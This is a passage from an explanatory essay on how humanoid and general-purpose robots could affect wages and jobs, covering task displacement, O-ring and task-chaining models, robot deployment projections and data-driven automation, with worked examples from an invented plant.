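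Robots also can't yet do all of a worker's tasks. On the evidence so far, a Digit might manage three of the eight tasks at the invented plant. The ceiling therefore applies to only some of the worker's hours, and what happens to the job depends on the remaining tasks.

Customers' preference for human workers matters least in factories, where few buyers know or care who stacked the cartons, and more in services. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) notes that industrial robots affect only manufacturing, which employs about 7.5% of workers, while legged robots could reach services, which employ around 80% in some developed economies. Suppose a café's customers would pay 50 cents more for a drink if a person served it, and a server handles 40 drinks an hour. The café could then pay a person $20 more an hour, raising a $15 wage ceiling to $35. Restrepo expects such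 preferences to weaken when the machine is much better, and asks whether parents would refuse a superior medical AI for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

Robots can lower wages before firms install them. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) models firms that can fill a vacancy by hiring someone or automate the job at a cost that varies from firm to firm. In the model, this option lets firms offer lower wages, even though most never automate. The threat to automate has to be credible, and it isn't yet for most of the work in the invented plant.

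### Losing a task and losing a job

Economists usually analyse automation task by task. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2019 framework, a machine *displaces* labour when it takes over a task, and new technology *reinstates* labour when it creates tasks that people do better. Lower costs may also increase sales, which raises demand for workers. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages and employment depend on all of these effects and on how the tasks in a job fit together.

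If a robot took over the three easier tasks in the invented plant, it would displace 1,050 hours of work. Someone would have to set out its materials and clear up after it, which would reinstate a few hours. Employees who used to stack cartons between other duties would have more time for those duties.

That extra time can make them more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which one badly done task spoils the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the model in simple terms. A worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it, and output is all the qualities multiplied together:

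output before automation = (*ah* ÷ *n*)ⁿ

If a machine takes over *k* tasks and does each with quality θ, the worker can spend more time on the others:

output after automation = θᵏ × (*ah* ÷ (*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a worker does four tasks, each with quality 1, and a machine with quality θ takes over one, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Output, the product of the four qualities, becomes θ × (4/3)³, or 2.37θ. It rises if θ is above 0.42, so even a fairly poor machine makes the worker more productive.

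This *focus effect* is probably weaker in manual work. A lawyer with more time may write a better contract, but a worker with a third more time to press in rubber feet won't do it a third better. The extra time could still help workers check finished parts or maintain machines better.

Higher productivity doesn't guarantee employment either. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten, the firm needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but more than ten workers if the lower price raises sales above a hundred. The usual rule is that employment grows if a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 1%, but this holds only if the price falls as fast as the labour in each unit. When labour is half the cost, even a free robot that halves the labour in each unit cuts the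 price by only 25%. To keep everyone employed, sales would have to double, which means rising about 2.4% for each 1% price cut, and few products are likely to see sales grow that much.

Pay also depends on which tasks remain. Gans cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the more or less expert parts of a job. If a robot loads the drilling machine and the machinist still sets it up, fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, and pay may rise. If AI handles the setup and the worker only loads the machine, almost anyone can do the job, and pay may fall even if the plant hires more people.

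### When a robot can take the whole bundle

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for people to do the rest, but automating every step lowers demand for human work.

Job losses can be sudden. Suppose an employee who costs $60,000 a year has five tasks, and the plant must keep the employee full-time until all five are automated. Automating the first four frees some hours but saves no wages, and automating the fifth saves the whole $60,000. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* therefore predicts that employers will try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks, and names trucking and warehousing as the most at risk. A reader of the article adds that workers with many tasks could become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs very suddenly.

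*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for sudden change. It treats work as a sequence of steps. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result, but when AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a *chain*, the person checks only the last.

In this invented example, a plant should have a robot sort parts even though a person is better at it. The robot empties a carton, sorts the contents into a kit and labels the kit. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, the robot repeats failed attempts, and a person needs 20 seconds for a check. Checking one step takes 21 seconds on average, including repeats, while sorting the parts by hand takes 15 seconds. If the person does the sorting, they also have to check the emptying and the labelling, which takes 57 seconds in all. If the robot does all three steps and the person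 checks only the finished kit, the average is 23 seconds.

Gradual improvement in a robot can have no effect for a while and then a large one. If the robot sorted parts correctly only 30% of the time, checking the whole chain would take 74 seconds, so the person would keep the sorting, as they would at 38%. At 39%, the chain would take less of the person's time, and the person would lose the task. This calculation counts only the person's time and ignores spoiled parts, which would raise the threshold in a real plant. A final check also can't reveal every earlier mistake, such as a loose rubber foot inside a sealed box.

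Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on AI in office work, using documented business processes and occupational task lists that a language model had put in order. The steps AI did tended to be next to each other. AI was more likely to do the same kind of step when it also did the steps around it, and it did less of the work where the steps it could do were scattered. These are correlations from an early stage of adoption, and the study doesn't cover robots.

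A robot cell usually automates one step and leaves the surrounding work to people, who then have more time for it. A general-purpose robot could do the surrounding work too, and in the hypothetical plant it must do so to pay for itself. The economic case for such robots is therefore strongest where they take over whole sets of tasks, and having varied work protects employees less from them than from earlier machines.

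At first, though, the plant might not dismiss anyone, because the employees who share the eight tasks all have other duties. It could use the freed hours to make more products, or to get by without replacing people who leave. If it did neither, the robot would add $80,000 a year to its costs without reducing its wage bill.

### Work that becomes worth doing

Cheap robot labour would also create demand for work that nobody pays for now. *What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?* lists examples such as preventive maintenance of buildings, cleaner public spaces, made-to-measure clothes, and repairs to shoes and phones that people now throw away.

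Suppose a pair of shoes costs $60 new and takes two hours to repair. At $30 an hour, the repair costs as much as a new pair. At $15 an hour it costs $30, and at $5 it costs $10. Cheaper work could also make it worthwhile to do many small factory tasks more often. A plant might clean its machines every day instead of every month, or check every part instead of one in twenty.

The article compares this with the cash machine, which for decades didn't reduce the number of bank tellers because banks opened more branches. A reader objects that the number of tellers has since been falling, and that demand for more labour may become demand for more robots. The wage ceiling supports the objection. If robots are plentiful and can do the shoe repairs at $15, the ceiling stays at $15 however much new repair work there is. New demand can raise pay while robots are scarce, or in connected tasks that robots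 can't do, such as advising a customer on whether the shoes are worth repairing.

Another reader points out that robots need copper, magnets and energy, so their labour will never be free. Repairs also need parts. If a pair of shoes needs a $25 sole, the repair costs $35 even with a $5 robot, and fewer customers will want it.

### How fast robots could become numerous

Crowe reports that Agility told investors it expects to deploy about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. If each ran 6,200 hours a year at half human speed, 25,000 robots would do the work of about 39,000 people. If Agility instead delivered 25,000 every year and each lasted five years, the fleet would eventually do the work of about 194,000 people.

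Both numbers are small compared with the manual workforce. Bangladesh alone had about 4 million garment workers in 2023, according to AP's *Bangladesh raises monthly minimum wage for garment workers to $113*. The International Federation of Robotics' figures imply roughly 330 million manufacturing employees worldwide.

The effect on wages would be small too. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* cites an estimate that one more industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowers wages by 0.42%. At that rate, adding 25,000 robots to a workforce of about 160 million Americans would lower wages by less than 0.1%. Humanoids may affect wages differently from the fixed arms used for that estimate, but their effect per robot would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion.

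Agility is only one company, however, and the industry is growing much faster than its projections suggest. Counterpoint Research's count points to about 54,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. The table extends that to 2035 at three growth rates, again assuming half human speed, 6,200 hours a year and a five-year life:

| Yearly growth | Shipments in 2035 | Robots in use | Equivalent workers | Share of 330 million |
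|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 million | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 0.9% |
| 60% | 3.7 million | 9.0 million | 14 million | 4% |
| 100% | 28 million | 54 million | 83 million | 25% |

Shipments grew roughly four- or fivefold in the year to mid-2026, so doubling every year would be a slowdown. But most of those robots went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, which are a limited market. To keep doubling shipments, makers need customers who save money by using the robots, and few if any customers have shown that they do.

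Growing output should also lower prices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a calculation by Todd that starts from 100,000 humanoids built so far and assumes that costs fall 20% each time the total doubles, as they have for solar panels. Costs would be 97.5% lower after 16.6 doublings, when the total would reach about 10 billion robots. The doubling scenario in the table includes only about nine of those doublings, which would cut the price of a $200,000 robot to about $26,000, within the range Roland Berger forecasts for 2035. Prices may fall more slowly because motors, batteries and steel parts are already mass-produced, so doubling the number of humanoids would increase manufacturers' experience with those parts by much less.

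Raw materials don't rule out making robots in very large numbers. A billion robots a year would be about ten times the number of cars made today, but a humanoid weighs roughly a tenth as much as a car, so the total weight would be similar. Digit 5, for example, weighs 129 kilograms.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that growth could become far faster once AI replaces factory managers and robots replace factory workers. Factories could then build more robots and factories without waiting for workers, and industrial output might double every few years or even months. This reasoning is sound if machines can do every necessary task. If they can do only 95% of the work of building a factory, the number of people available for the other 5% still limits how many factories can be built, as Growiec's model implies. Installing and repairing equipment seem likely to be among the last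 tasks to be automated, because each site and each breakdown is different.

Existing employers would also need time to reorganise work at each plant, approve the robot's safety and find enough tasks for it. Fornino and Manera's employment estimates suggest that such adjustment costs slow automation more than robot prices do. New factories could avoid much of this delay because their owners can design them for robots from the start.

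If robots learned to make robots, labour's share of income could keep shrinking. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, show that it tends towards zero under certain conditions, including that robots can reproduce the robot workforce. This is because people can keep buying more machines but can't multiply their own labour. A smaller share needn't mean lower pay. In an earlier version, *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*, Mookherjee and Ray found that displacement is gradual and real wages could rise indefinitely. Households that owned shares in the robots would gain in any case, but whether those with only their labour to sell also gained would depend on which of these models is right.

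### Automation that feeds on data from use

Robots may also become more capable as more of them work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this feedback. In the model, every task generates data, whether a person or a machine does it, and the data make machines better at that task. When machines become cheaper than people, they take over the task, do more of it and generate more data. People who do a task therefore help train their own replacements, as workers who wear sensors for robot developers already do.

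Whether machines eventually do everything depends on two quantities. One is σ, which measures how easily the output of one task can stand in for that of another. The other is η, which measures how strongly additional data improve the machines. If each task's data help only that task, full automation follows when

σ ≤ 1 ÷ η

When tasks depend on each other, the economy can't grow without doing more of the tasks that have little data as well as those that have plenty. Doing more of them generates data until machines can do them too, so wages rise for a while and then stagnate. When σ is above 1 ÷ η, machines concentrate on the tasks with the most data, people keep the rest, and wages grow without limit. Workers therefore do better when their tasks are easier to substitute, which is surprising because in most models workers earn more when they are harder to replace.

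Even full automation takes a long time in the model. If the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks done by people falls as a power of time. For example, if the share halved each time the elapsed time quadrupled, it would be 50% after four years, 25% after 16 and 12.5% after 64. People keep these last tasks because they do them more cheaply than machines could. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, growth becomes explosive but long-run wages still stagnate.

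The small tasks in the invented plant are likely to be among the last to be automated, because they generate so little data. If a hundred of Robotera's parcel sorters each work seven hours a night, they produce 700 hours of data per night, while folding leaflets at the plant produces 350 hours in a year.

Small tasks could be automated sooner if data from large ones helped robots learn them. Farboodi and colleagues find that if such spillovers connect all tasks, even indirectly, machines eventually do everything, whatever the values of σ and η. Figure's household tests are good evidence that spillovers exist in manual work, since pretraining on recordings of mostly unrelated activities raised success from 8% to 56%. If spillovers are weak, there can still be a long period in which machines do most of the work in a core of tasks with plenty of data, while people do most of the work in other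 tasks. Moving totes and sorting parcels could become such a core, with most of the plant's eight tasks outside it.

Employers have too little reason to correct this imbalance, because an employer that teaches a robot to fold leaflets doesn't consider how valuable the resulting data is to everyone else. Farboodi and colleagues calculate that when tasks depend on each other, it would be more efficient to put extra machines into tasks with little data early on. Subsidising robots in small, varied plants would have a similar effect, but those robots would also compete sooner with the people who work there.
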